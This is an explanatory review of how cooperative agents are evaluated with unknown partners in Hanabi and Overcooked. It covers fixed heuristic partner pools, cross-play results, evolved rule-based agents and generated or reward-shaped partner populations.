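# Estimating performance with unknown partners from a fixed pool of heuristic agents

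## Ad hoc teamwork, Hanabi and what a partner pool measures

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) that can cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Warehouse robots from rival manufacturers face this problem when they share a floor, and so does a software assistant on its first day with a new user. A common way to measure how well an agent copes is to have it play with each program in a set, known as a partner pool, and average the scores. The partners are often heuristic, meaning they follow rules that people wrote by hand. The average is easy to compute, but it is much less clear what it implies about partners outside the pool.

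### Stone's challenge and its test procedure

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea of ad hoc teamwork to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They open with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park, where strangers rush to help. The strangers all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build agents that do well in situations like this.

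*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses three assumptions to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from related problems. The agent has had no earlier opportunity to coordinate with its teammates. It cannot control how they work, although its actions may influence theirs. The agent and its teammates share a common objective, though some teammates may also have side goals of their own.

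To make the challenge testable, Stone and colleagues specified a procedure for comparing two agents. It needs a domain of tasks, a numerical score and a pool A of possible teammates. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Draw a task from the domain, for example a soccer match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team of two or more from the pool, accepting only teams whose expected score reaches a set minimum.
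3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put one tested agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the other tested agent.

After many rounds, the agent with the larger total counts as the better ad hoc team player. Both agents get the same tasks and teammates, so neither benefits from easier tasks or better teammates. The minimum score keeps out hopeless partners, since every member of the pool must belong to at least one team that can reach it. The tested agents may know what the pool contains, but they do not know in advance which members they will get.

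Stone and colleagues' procedure shows that one agent is better than the other only "over the set of possible teammates A", and the experimenter chooses A. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) say in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* that nobody can properly measure ad hoc performance without some set of teammates in mind.

### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on partner pools comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark for AI research. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each correctly placed card earns a point, so a perfect game scores 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their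 own.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses one of the team's eight shared information tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every card in a teammate's hand that matches, which reveals that the remaining cards do not match. A discard recovers one token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one in order. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn.

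Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, using the eight tokens it starts with, up to 17 that it recovers by discarding, and up to four that it earns by finishing stacks. That is too few to give the colour and rank of all 25 cards, so good players convey more with each hint by using conventions, which are shared understandings of what an action implies beyond its literal content.

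Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, which also assembled the pool of seven rule-based partners that later work often reuses. The red 1 is already on the table and the other stacks are empty. A teammate holds a second red 1, which is now useless, and a blue 1, which can be played. A hint of "1" would point to both cards, while a hint of "blue" points only to the playable one. Taken literally, the "blue" hint reveals the card's colour but not whether it can be played. A teammate who assumes that hints pick out playable cards will correctly play it at once, but one who doesn't will wait for a second hint, so the team uses two hint tokens on one card.

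Researchers score a Hanabi game in two ways when the team loses its third life. The published rules, which *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (2016) reprints, give the team zero. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) calls this strict scoring, and uses the term lenient scoring when the team keeps the points it had already earned. A team that has placed 14 cards when it loses its third life scores 0 under strict scoring and 14 under lenient scoring. Much of the early research used lenient scoring, as did the 2018 Hanabi competition.

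The choice between lenient and strict scoring matters a great deal with unfamiliar partners, who misread each other more often. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two trained agents. They scored leniently, keeping the points from games in which the players lost all three lives. With the weaker agent, the humans averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. Strict scoring would have given those games zero, so the average would have been at most 3.75, with only three of the twenty games counting for at most 25 points each.

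### Why a high self-play score need not carry over

In self-play, which the Hanabi competition calls mirror play, every player is a copy of the same agent. In mixed play, the tested agent plays with different agents from a pool. Cross-play pairs agents trained separately, possibly with the same method.

A toy game from Hu and colleagues shows how self-play can mislead. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the 1.0 levers, and the pair gets the maximum score because the copy makes the same choice. A second agent from a separate training run also settles on a 1.0 lever, but the two agents match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the sensible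 choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the highest self-play score never selects it.

Hanabi offers many more such arbitrary choices. One agent in the same study named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run of the same training method treated that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each did very well with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods. The methods' average self-play scores were nearly equal, between 23.93 and 24.09, but their cross-play averages were 2.52, 15.32, 17.65 and 22.07.

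The best response to a given partner is the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that scores highest with that partner. When self-play training converges, each copy of the agent is at least close to a best response to the other copy, but nothing in the training makes it a good response to other partners.

A low score can come from a poor agent or a poor partner, and best responses also help tell which. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with a ready-made suite of test partners, divides the score with each partner by an estimate of the best score anyone could reach with that partner. None of the agents that Canaan and colleagues trained in 2020 averaged more than 0.01 points with a partner that picks legal moves at random, even though one of them had trained with that partner, so a zero with it is no evidence of the tested agent's quality.

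### From pool average to forecast

The gap between measuring and forecasting is easiest to see in symbols. Let s(a, p) stand for the average score that agent a would reach with partner p over a very long run of games. Call the partners that the agent will meet in actual use the target population. The quantity that a forecast needs is the expected score over that population:

V(a) = E[s(a, P)], where P is a partner drawn at random from the target population.

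The quantity that a test with J pool partners delivers, apart from the luck of the cards, is the pool average:

M(a) = (1/J) × [s(a, p₁) + s(a, p₂) + … + s(a, p_J)].

*JaxAHT* states the goal of ad hoc teamwork as an expectation of the first kind, taken over a distribution of evaluation teammates. It then follows common practice and weights every teammate in the evaluation set equally, which turns the expectation into the plain mean. This is harmless if the target population consists of exactly those partners in equal shares, but V and M can differ for any other population.

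Suppose the pool holds one partner of each of three types, but in actual use the agent will meet the third type 70% of the time.

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Share of target population | 10% | 20% | 70% | |
| Agent A, score | 18 | 15 | 3 | pool 12.0, target 6.9 |
| Agent B, score | 11 | 11 | 11 | pool 11.0, target 11.0 |

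Agent A wins on the pool but loses badly in use. Anyone who knows the true share of games with each partner can correct for this by weighting the scores accordingly. A partner missing from the pool is a harder problem. Suppose agent A will play half its games with the three pool partners, in equal shares, and the other half with a fourth partner outside the pool. Its expected score is then 6 plus half of its expected score with the fourth partner, so it could be anywhere from 6 to 18.5 points. More games with the three pool partners would not narrow that range.

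Spreads like agent A's occur in practice. Under strict scoring, an agent that Canaan and colleagues trained in 2020 with a single rule-based partner averaged 15.92 points with that partner, 14.91 with another rule-based agent and 6.26 with a third. It averaged 8.05 over the full pool of seven, but scored close to that with only one of them.

### Three questions for one number

Whether a pool average is a good measurement depends on what it is meant to estimate. The simplest target is the score with the exact partners in the pool. The pool average estimates this directly, and more games can make the estimate as precise as needed. When the 2020 study by Canaan and colleagues paired self-play agents with the rule-based pool, it used 1,000 games per pairing and had a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in a mean) of 0.17 points or less.

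An evaluator may also want to estimate the score with new partners of the same kind. For trained partners, "same kind" has a fairly exact meaning, which is partners trained by the same method with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls a test with such partners intra-algorithm cross-play, and a test with partners from other training methods inter-algorithm cross-play. Hand-written partners have no training seed to change. A programmer who writes seven lists of rules has not drawn them from any distribution, so anyone forecasting the score with an eighth has to argue for what the eighth would be like.

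Finally, the partners an agent meets in use may be of a different kind. Hu and colleagues suggested cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for this case, reasoning that agents that fail with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to succeed with less similar partners, let alone people. A low cross-play score is a useful warning, but agents that score well may still fail with other kinds of partner. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues tested five agents from separate self-play runs of Rainbow, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error. The agents averaged between 18.56 and 19.08 when paired within their group, but only between 3.69 and 4.67 with the seven rule-based partners. Weak partners explain part of that drop, since two of the seven score almost nothing with anybody under strict scoring. They do not explain most of it, because Piers, one of the seven, averages 11.50 with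 the same partners. Doing well with the rule-based partners does not guarantee success with similar agents either. A Rainbow agent trained with all seven averaged 10.38 with them but only 5.62 with a copy of itself.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured one way in which people differ from rule-based partners. For every card played, they computed the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. A large positive difference means that players often succeeded with plays that looked risky given that information. In pairs of human players from an online Hanabi site, the difference was 26.2 percentage points. In pairs of simulated rule-based agents it was −0.6, largely because those agents mostly played cards that could not fail.

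The human figure probably lies near the top of the range, since the site's community publishes its own system of conventions. A positive gap also doesn't prove that players are using a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards produces one too. The contrast still matters for forecasting play with people from a heuristic pool. IGGI, a rule-based agent that plays only cards it can establish as safe, averages a respectable 16.85 points with Piers in the 2020 tables of Canaan and colleagues. Experienced human players expect a partner to act on a half-identified card, so IGGI's score with Piers doesn't indicate how it would do with them.

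## The case for a small pool of hand-written partners

People are the most realistic partners for testing how well an agent works with strangers, and *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for measuring cooperation with unseen partners, treats them as close to perfect for the purpose. But studies with people are slow and expensive, so a research group can't repeat one every time it changes its agent. Trained partners are cheaper, but they may resemble the partners that the agent practised with. *ZSC-Eval* compares two groups of self-play agents trained by the same method with different random seeds and finds them similar, so an agent that practised with one group has in effect already practised with the other.

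Testing rival methods by pairing their trained agents with one another has a related flaw. Some of the partners may come from a method's own training group, which inflates its score, and removing them means each method is tested with a different set of partners.

Hand-written partners largely avoid these problems. No training method produced them, so they don't inherently resemble one competitor's practice partners. They take almost no compute to run. Their behavior doesn't change with fatigue or practice, so an evaluator can repeat the same test next year. If a score looks odd, the evaluator can read the partner's rules to find out why.

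Researchers can also check the claim of independence. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tests agents with scripted partners that have strong habits in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Based on counts of events in each partner's games, the scripted partners differed more from the rest, on average, than the training partners did. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) tests agents in separate rounds, one with partners generated by the competing methods and one with only predefined heuristics, so no competing method supplied the partners in the second round.

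Recent papers still use hand-written partners. *ROTATE* (2025) tests its agents with a mixture of trained and hand-programmed partners, including an Overcooked cook that only collects onions and puts them in pots. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a study of robots that receive a parcel from a partner, uses scripted partners that never appear in training and tests every pairing on the same 200 scenarios.

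The main practical objection is the labour. *ZSC-Eval* calls rule-based partners "controllable" but hard to extend, because writing expert rules for a complex environment is difficult and the results may lack variety. Hanabi requires much less labour because a library of ready-made rules exists. In *fossgalaxy/hanabi*, the public code behind the 2017 pool, Walton-Rivers and Williams explain that most of their rule-based agents are the same program with different sets of rules. On each turn the program goes down an ordered list and takes the action given by the first rule that applies, so a programmer can create a new partner by writing a new list.

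### The seven partners

Walton-Rivers and colleagues took some of their partners from earlier research and wrote others themselves. Internal and Outer copy two agents that Osawa designed for two-player Hanabi. IGGI is a variant of Cautious, an agent based on how people play, and Piers is a bolder variant of IGGI. Flawed is designed to play badly. The table gives the main habits of all seven. A card is "safe" if the agent can establish that it is playable.

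| Partner | Plays a card when | Hints and discards | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Random | chance selects it | any legal move | every move |
| Internal | it is safe | discards useless cards, then hints at playable ones, but forgets what teammates already know | many hints, last-resort discards |
| Outer | it is safe | like Internal, but gives only new information | last-resort discards |
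| IGGI | it is safe | hints at playable cards, then discards a useless card or its oldest | none named in its rules |
| Van den Bergh | it is at least 60% likely to be playable, or safe if one life is left | discards certainly useless cards, then hints at playable cards, useless cards or as much as possible | none named in its rules |
| Piers | it is safe, or at least 60% likely to be playable with more than one life left | hints at playable cards, and at disposable ones when tokens run low | a rare fallback hint |
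| Flawed | it is at least 25% likely to be playable | hints at random while tokens last | all hints |

The Van den Bergh agent is named after the lead researcher of the team that designed it. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, reports that the team searched 48 combinations of rules for the one that scored highest, whereas Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute the agent to a genetic algorithm.

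The last column of the table covers only the randomness stated in the rules. When Canaan and colleagues rewrote the agents in 2020, they found that some hint rules also break ties at random. IGGI's rules also don't cover every situation. A player cannot discard while the team has all eight hint tokens, so if IGGI has no safe card to play and sees no playable card to hint at, none of its five rules applies. This can happen on the first turn, since in about 15% of two-player deals the partner's opening hand has no 1s. Anyone who rewrites IGGI has to choose what it does in this situation.

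Piers follows these rules in order:

1. If the deck is empty and more than one life is left, play the card most likely to be playable, whatever the odds.
2. Play a safe card.
3. If more than one life is left, play the card most likely to be playable, provided the chance is at least 60%.
4. Tell a teammate the colour or rank of a card that they can play now.
5. If fewer than four hint tokens are left, give a hint that lets a teammate recognise a card as disposable.
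6. Discard a card that is known to be useless.
7. Discard the oldest card.
8. Give a random hint.
9. Discard a random card.

Flawed has a shorter list:

1. Play a safe card.
2. Play the card most likely to be playable, provided the chance is at least 25%.
3. Give a random hint.
4. Discard a card that is known to be useless.
5. Discard the oldest card.
6. Discard a random card.

The random discard at the end of each list never happens, because the agent will already have discarded its oldest card if a discard is legal. Piers gives a random hint only when all eight tokens are available and no earlier rule applies.

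### One turn, rule by rule

Suppose Piers is playing a two-player game with three lives and three hint tokens left. The red, blue and green stacks each hold a 1, the white and yellow stacks are empty, and nobody has discarded a card. Piers knows that one of its five cards is a 2 and that the others are not. Its partner holds a red 2 but knows nothing about that card. The partner's other four cards are neither playable nor 2s.

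The deck still has cards, so the end-of-game gamble does not apply. Piers's 2 might be white or yellow, so it isn't safe to play. The 60% rule comes next. In *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle explain that the program lists the cards that could be in a given position and divides the number of playable ones by the total. The deck has ten 2s and Piers can see one in its partner's hand, which leaves nine. Five of those are playable (one red, two blue and two green), so the chance is 5/9, or 56%. Each of Piers's other cards has a 6/33 chance, or 18%. No card reaches 60%, so Piers moves on to the fourth rule and gives a hint about its partner's red 2.

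If the partner had held a 5 instead of the red 2, the count would have been six playable cards out of ten, or exactly 60%, so Piers would have played its 2 at a 40% risk of losing a life. A program that didn't count the partner's hand would do the same in the original position. Canaan and colleagues warn that the rules for playing a card differ in whether they account for visible cards. People can read a rule list in a minute, but two programs that fit the same one-line description can still act differently.

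Flawed would play the 2 at once, since 56% is far above its threshold. It would probably have gambled even without a hint, because an unknown card at the start of a two-player game has about a 30% chance of being a 1, and so playable, which is enough for Flawed. This gambling explains why its average never exceeded 0.16 points with any of the seven partners under the strict scoring of the 2020 tests. Walton-Rivers and colleagues intended that a teammate could rescue Flawed by repeatedly telling it which cards are playable, since it plays those first.

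### The 2017 experiment

Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested eleven agents with the seven partners. They generated 200 deals and used each one for teams of two, three, four and five players. Every agent played each deal twice with every partner, for 200 × 4 × 7 × 2 = 11,200 games per agent. The repeat matters because partners that choose randomly can turn the same deal into a different game. The deal also fixed the tested agent's seat, so all eleven agents faced the same conditions.

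In the larger teams, all the tested agent's teammates were copies of one partner, so a five-player game with IGGI had four copies of IGGI. This is less varied than a game with four different partners, but it makes a bad result easier to interpret. Bard and colleagues later recommended the same arrangement, because different partners may clash with each other and make the team fail regardless of the tested agent.

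Six of the tested agents were members of the pool. The other five used search, choosing moves by simulating how the game might continue. Three of these looked only one move ahead and then completed each simulated game with the rules of IGGI, Flawed or Legal Random. IS-MCTS looked further ahead. It repeatedly filled in the hidden cards at random, consistent with the information it had, and explored the moves each player might make. Predictor IS-MCTS did the same, except that it had a copy of its actual partner's program and used it to predict the partner's moves. The copy had a different random seed, so it reproduced the partner's strategy but not the outcome of its random choices.

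The scores below are averages under lenient scoring.

| Tested agent | All games | 2 players | 5 players | With Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 11.91 | 10.26 | 3.24 |
| One-move search, IGGI rules | 10.97 | 11.79 | 10.09 | 3.21 |
| IGGI | 10.96 | 11.76 | 10.09 | 3.26 |
| Van den Bergh | 10.88 | 10.55 | 10.29 | 3.23 |
| Predictor IS-MCTS | 10.74 | 8.36 | 11.02 | 4.82 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 10.55 | 9.62 | 2.96 |
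| IS-MCTS | 5.90 | 4.80 | 7.14 | 1.80 |
| One-move search, random rules | 5.45 | 3.84 | 6.95 | 1.78 |
| One-move search, Flawed rules | 5.06 | 3.61 | 6.48 | 1.67 |
| Flawed | 5.02 | 3.52 | 6.45 | 1.59 |
| Legal Random | 4.59 | 1.68 | 6.53 | 1.65 |

The pool clearly separates competent agents from incompetent ones. The gap between Outer and IS-MCTS is more than four points, while the standard errors are 0.06 or less. The order near the top is less informative. Piers leads Van den Bergh by 0.30 points, and both, like the other pool members under test, played a seventh of their games with copies of themselves. Team size also affects the order. Predictor was the best of all eleven agents in games with three, four and five players, but came fifth overall because it did poorly in two-player games. Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute that result to its simulations, in which Predictor's own later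 moves were random and so made up a larger share of all moves when it had fewer teammates.

Predictor's score with Flawed is the most instructive result. It averaged 4.82 points, against 3.26 for the next best agent. IS-MCTS without the partner model scored 1.80, so knowing the partner added more than three points. This shows that adapting to Flawed can raise the score, which makes Flawed a useful test despite its terrible play. But a normal ad hoc agent would not have its partner's program, so Predictor's score doesn't show how well such an agent could do.

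Hand-written partners make this kind of experiment practical because they choose moves quickly. Predictor had one second per move and ran its copy of the partner throughout its simulations, which is feasible only if the partner chooses almost instantly. Walton-Rivers and colleagues note in their competition paper that modelling a partner that itself uses tree search would take too much computation.

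The same experiment also affected which agents were in the pool. The team considered a "hat-guessing" agent, which uses a prearranged code to pack instructions for several players into a single hint, but left it out because a copy of it inside Predictor would have needed to see Predictor's own cards. That choice made sense for a study of partner modelling, but it kept an unusual convention out of the pool.

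### A stand-in for undisclosed partners

In 2018, two of the 2017 paper's authors helped organise a Hanabi competition at a conference on computational intelligence and games. In its mixed track, each entry would play with partners whose identities the organisers kept secret. Agents had only 40 milliseconds per move.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, used the seven agents from 2017 as a substitute for the secret partners. They expected scores with this pool to be a "good indicator" of competition scores because the organisers had used the same pool in their own research, it contained both strong and deliberately weak agents, and some of the agents were deterministic while others made random choices.

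The organisers' earlier use of the pool is good evidence about which partners they will choose, because people who have written a set of partners and published the code are likely to use some of them again. Consistent with this, they chose the rule-based agents from their 2017 paper as the sample agents for the 2019 competition, on the grounds that these better reflected the range of ability that their rules could produce. But this reasoning depends entirely on who selects the partners, so it gives an entrant some basis for a forecast about this competition but not about human players or another group's agents.

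Mixing strong and weak agents in the pool guards against tuning an agent only to good partners. Such an agent may trust every hint and then score badly when a partner's hints mean nothing. But a weak partner can be of little help in telling good agents apart. In the 2017 results, Piers, IGGI, Van den Bergh, Outer and the one-move search with IGGI's rules all scored between 2.96 and 3.26 with Flawed. Flawed is one of seven partners, so these differences can change the gaps between the agents' overall averages by only about 0.04 points.

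A pool can also vary in skill without varying much in conventions. Bard and colleagues recommend checking a pool's diversity with a table of how its members score with one another, and Canaan and colleagues published one for these seven in 2020. IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh score about as well with one another as with copies of themselves, with all three mixed-pair averages and all three self-play averages between 15.87 and 17.23. The three agents take different risks but readily act on each other's hints, so they are close to being one partner for the purpose of testing whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar convention.

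Mixing deterministic and random partners is a limited test of how an agent will play with strangers, because random hints only show whether it can cope with noise. An unknown partner is more likely to follow a consistent convention the agent hasn't seen, such as always pointing out the card to discard. An agent that has learned to discount noise can still misread that partner every time.

Together, these reasons made the pool a sensible bet in 2018. The secret partners would run on the organisers' software, which came with a large library of rules, so agents built from those rules were the obvious candidates. The case for the pool applied only to that setting, and the argument from skill and randomness would not have been enough without the connection to the organisers.

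### Evolving an agent with the pool

Canaan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the better candidates from each generation and recombines them. Each candidate was an ordered list of 50 distinct rules, later 72, and the first population consisted of 200 random orderings. The algorithm then repeated the following steps for 500 generations:

1. Score every candidate with the seven partners, using 20 games for each partner and team size, or 560 games in all. All candidates in a generation get the same deals.
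2. Carry the best 20 candidates over unchanged.
3. Choose parents for the rest by drawing five candidates at a time and taking the best of the five.
4. Combine pairs of parents into new lists, and occasionally swap two rules within a list. Both operations keep each rule from appearing twice.

One such run takes about 56 million games. No study with people could come close to that number, and partners that need a second per move would make the run far too slow. Because hand-written partners need little compute, the team could use the pool for training as well as testing.

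A candidate's score over 560 games depends partly on luck, so the team retested the ten best lists after the last generation and kept the winner. They then measured its score over 56,000 games, with a standard error of 0.02. The table shows results for mixed play with the pool and, from separate runs, for mirror play. The starting figures are the best comparable results from earlier work.

| Step | Mixed play | Mirror play |
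|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 11.18 | 18.16 |
| Evolved order of existing rules | 11.45 | 18.38 |
| New rules added | 11.50 | 19.07 |
| Separate lists for two players and for larger teams | 11.65 | 19.32 |

The mixed-play baseline of 11.18 is Piers's score from 2017. When the new team checked the partners, Piers scored 11.28, so the like-for-like improvement was 0.37 points rather than the 0.47 measured from the 2017 score. Most of the improvement came from reordering existing rules and specialising by team size. The new rules added only 0.05, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference. Canaan and colleagues note that scores with this pool are naturally low because it includes deliberately bad partners.

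In mirror play, by contrast, the new rules added 0.69 points. One of them, PlayJustHinted, plays a card that a teammate has just hinted at, on the assumption that the hint meant "play this". It came first in 24 of the 30 best lists evolved for mirror play but in only 13 of the 30 evolved for mixed play. The team suggests this is because Legal Random and Flawed hint at random, which makes it risky to read intentions into hints. Rules that choose the least ambiguous hint were also less popular in mixed play, where they were the highest-priority hint rule in 7 of the 30 best lists, compared with 19 of 30 in mirror play. A rule that gives complete information about a playable card did well in mixed play, probably because several partners won't play a card until they have that information.

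The evolved lists had therefore adapted to the habits of these seven partners, which was the algorithm's purpose. The score of 11.65 comes from a final 56,000 games that used new deals but the same partners, so it measures very precisely how well the agent plays with partners it had trained with. The team could only "hope" for a good result with the competition's secret partners.

One result is evidence for the quality of the hand-written agents. The best list evolved from the existing rules plays a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable while more than one life is left, and otherwise tries to hint at a playable card. The algorithm started with random orderings and could choose among several thresholds, but it arrived at the same 60% that Piers and Van den Bergh already used.

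The playing-strength results from 2017 and 2018 have since been surpassed. By 2020, the trained agents of Hu and colleagues averaged about 24 points in two-player self-play. The partners from the earlier work are still used, however. *JaxAHT* includes what it calls the Walton-Rivers heuristic suite among its Hanabi test partners, and argues that a standard set is necessary because results are not comparable when each research group designs its own. Bard and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the field would come to share such "canonical agent pools".

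The pool has changed slightly since 2017. *JaxAHT* leaves out Legal Random and includes Cautious, which Walton-Rivers and colleagues described in 2017 but did not use as a partner. It also adds SmartBot, a much stronger agent that assumes its teammates are SmartBots too when it interprets their moves. Replacing a partner that moves at random with a careful one raises almost any competent agent's average, so an average over the 2026 suite is not comparable with the 11.18 that Piers scored in 2017.

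## The case for generated, varied or hidden pools

The agent that Canaan's team evolved in 2018 did well with the seven known partners partly because the algorithm had fitted it to their habits. Canaan and colleagues discussed this problem in their 2019 paper. Other teams can specialise their agents to a published test pool, and a good score is then weak evidence of how well an agent would play with any other teammate. But nobody else can repeat the test if the pool is kept secret.

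*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) discusses other drawbacks of secrecy. Once the organisers reveal the partners, a newcomer's score is no longer comparable with those of the original entrants, who played without knowing them. An entrant can also do well with a secret pool either by adapting during play or because its designers guessed the partners correctly, and the score doesn't separate the two. The 2018 team made such a guess by betting on the seven published agents.

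Organisers can keep a pool hidden but usable by running the partners on their own server. *JaxAHT* describes a Hanabi challenge that does this for its test partners, which imitate people. Anyone can repeat a test while the server runs, but they can't read the partner's program when a score looks odd.

Canaan and colleagues proposed instead publishing a generator, an algorithm that produces a new pool each time someone runs it. To be useful, it must produce pools whose agents differ from one another, or a single fixed strategy could suit them all. A fixed pool can also meet this requirement, but the generator's pools must differ from run to run as well, since otherwise a tested agent could recognise its partner and look up a reply prepared in advance.

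The 2019 paper measures variety in three ways. It counts the positions at which two agents' rule lists differ, checks how often the agents choose the same action in the same game state, and compares their score as a pair with their scores in self-play. The comparisons of actions and scores are more informative, because agents with different rules can still play the same way if the rules that differ never take effect.

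### A map with 400 niches

The generator uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible behaviours into niches and looks for the best solution in each, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm looks for one best solution overall. Other researchers first used MAP-Elites to prepare many walking styles for a six-legged robot, so that the robot could switch to one that still worked if it was damaged.

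For Hanabi, Canaan and colleagues defined the niches with two measures, both running from 0 to 1:

- **Risk aversion** is the average probability that a card is playable when the agent plays it, judging only by the literal content of hints and the cards in view.
- **Communicativeness** is the share of turns on which the agent gives a hint, out of those on which a hint token is available.

They cut each scale into 20 equal intervals, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 niches. Suppose an agent hints on 47% of the turns when it could, and the cards it plays have an average chance of 82%. It belongs in the niche with communicativeness from 0.45 to 0.50 and risk aversion from 0.80 to 0.85. The algorithm fills the map as follows:

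1. Create 10,000 random lists of 15 rules each, taken from a library of 135 rules.
2. Have each candidate play 100 two-player games with a copy of itself. Record its average score and its two behaviour measures, which determine its niche.
3. If the niche is empty, put the candidate there. Otherwise, have the current occupant play another 100 games and keep whichever agent scores higher.
4. Make a new candidate from the occupant of a randomly chosen niche. Half the time, mix its rules with those of another occupant. Then replace each rule with a random one with a probability of 10%.
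5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total reaches one million candidates.

As in 2018, the retest in step 3 guards against lucky scores.

The first run filled 326 niches with agents that scored above zero. The best agent, from the niche in the example above, averaged 20.51 points in self-play. Most of the empty niches combined very little hinting with high or low risk aversion. For instance, an agent that plays only near-certain cards never learns enough to play one if its partner almost never hints.

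The 2020 version replaced risk aversion with information per play because a partner can't calculate risk aversion during a game. Risk aversion depends on the cards an agent can see, which include the partner's own hand, and players can't see their own hands. Information per play records whether an agent knows the colour, the rank, both or neither for each card it plays, and then puts the average on a scale from 0 to 1. A partner can calculate this because everyone at the table knows which hints a player has received.

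### What happened when the agents met

Each paper reports three runs of the generator and uses lenient scoring. The key comparison pairs agents that occupy the same niche in different runs.

| | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Niches filled in each run | 326, 326, 324 | 311, 311, 310 |
| Average self-play score | 8.10 | 10.04 |
| Average score with the same niche's agent from another run | 8.07 | 10.02 |
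| Same action in the same game state | 58% | 62% |

On average, two agents from the same niche in different runs had the same rule at fewer than one of their 15 rule positions. They chose the same action about 60% of the time, from an average of 13 legal actions. Yet they scored as well together as with copies of themselves, so their differences did not cause misunderstandings.

Agents scored lower with partners from different niches. In the first run of 2019, Canaan and colleagues tested every pairing and found an average score of 6.64 points, compared with 8.20 in self-play. Neighbours on the map chose the same action in up to 66% of game states, while agents at opposite ends agreed in as few as 7%.

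The small difference between runs makes results easier to compare. In the 2020 paper, Canaan and colleagues took the agent with the best average in the first population and tested it with all three populations. It scored 12.12, 12.26 and 12.19, so a research group that generated its own pool would have got almost the same score as one that used the original.

This similarity also means that a fresh pool protects less against specialisation. The 2020 team built a table listing, for each niche, the member of the population that played best with that niche's agent. They then tested an "oracle" that was told its partner's niche and played as the agent listed for it. The oracle averaged 12.99 points with the population used to build the table and 12.59 with the other two. Someone who built such a table from one published run would therefore keep nearly all its benefit with a fresh pool, provided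 they could identify each partner's niche.

An agent that tried to identify its partner's niche during play averaged 10.37 with its own population, compared with 12.25 for a "generalist" that never adapted. It misjudged information per play by 0.27 on average, or more than five niches. Canaan and colleagues suspect that the partners' behaviour shifted with the hints they received, so measurements from self-play no longer described them. If so, partners spread evenly over the map in self-play may bunch together when they play with the tested agent.

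Agents also needed little adaptation to do well with this pool. The generalist used one strategy for every partner and still reached 94% of the oracle's score. The oracle could only choose replies from within the population, so a better-trained agent might gain more from adapting. Even so, the pool did not clearly meet the team's aim of ruling out a single strategy that works well with every partner.

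The 2019 results suggest why. The paper maps the best partner for each of the 326 agents in the first pool. Only 51 agents are the best partner for any member of the pool, and eight neighbouring ones account for 155 of the 326. The agents differed more in how they behaved than in how best to play with them.

### Selecting partners by their best responses

*ZSC-Eval* addresses this by choosing partners according to the best responses to them. It trains these partners with varied reward functions instead of using rule-based ones.

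In Overcooked, every partner receives some reward for completed orders. It also receives a bonus or penalty each time certain events occur:

partner's reward = game reward + w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

The weights w come from a short list of values. Taking an onion from the dispenser, for example, can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points, and so can taking a dish. A partner that loses 20 points per onion and gains 10 per dish will tend to leave the onions to its teammate. At most three events can have a non-zero weight, which excludes very strange combinations, and the game reward discourages sabotage.

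The partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only the ordinary game reward. Training produces a partner with a particular habit and an approximate best response to that partner. The toolkit discards any partner that can't deliver a single soup even with its best response. It selects up to 30 test partners from up to 194 candidates, and the set includes earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

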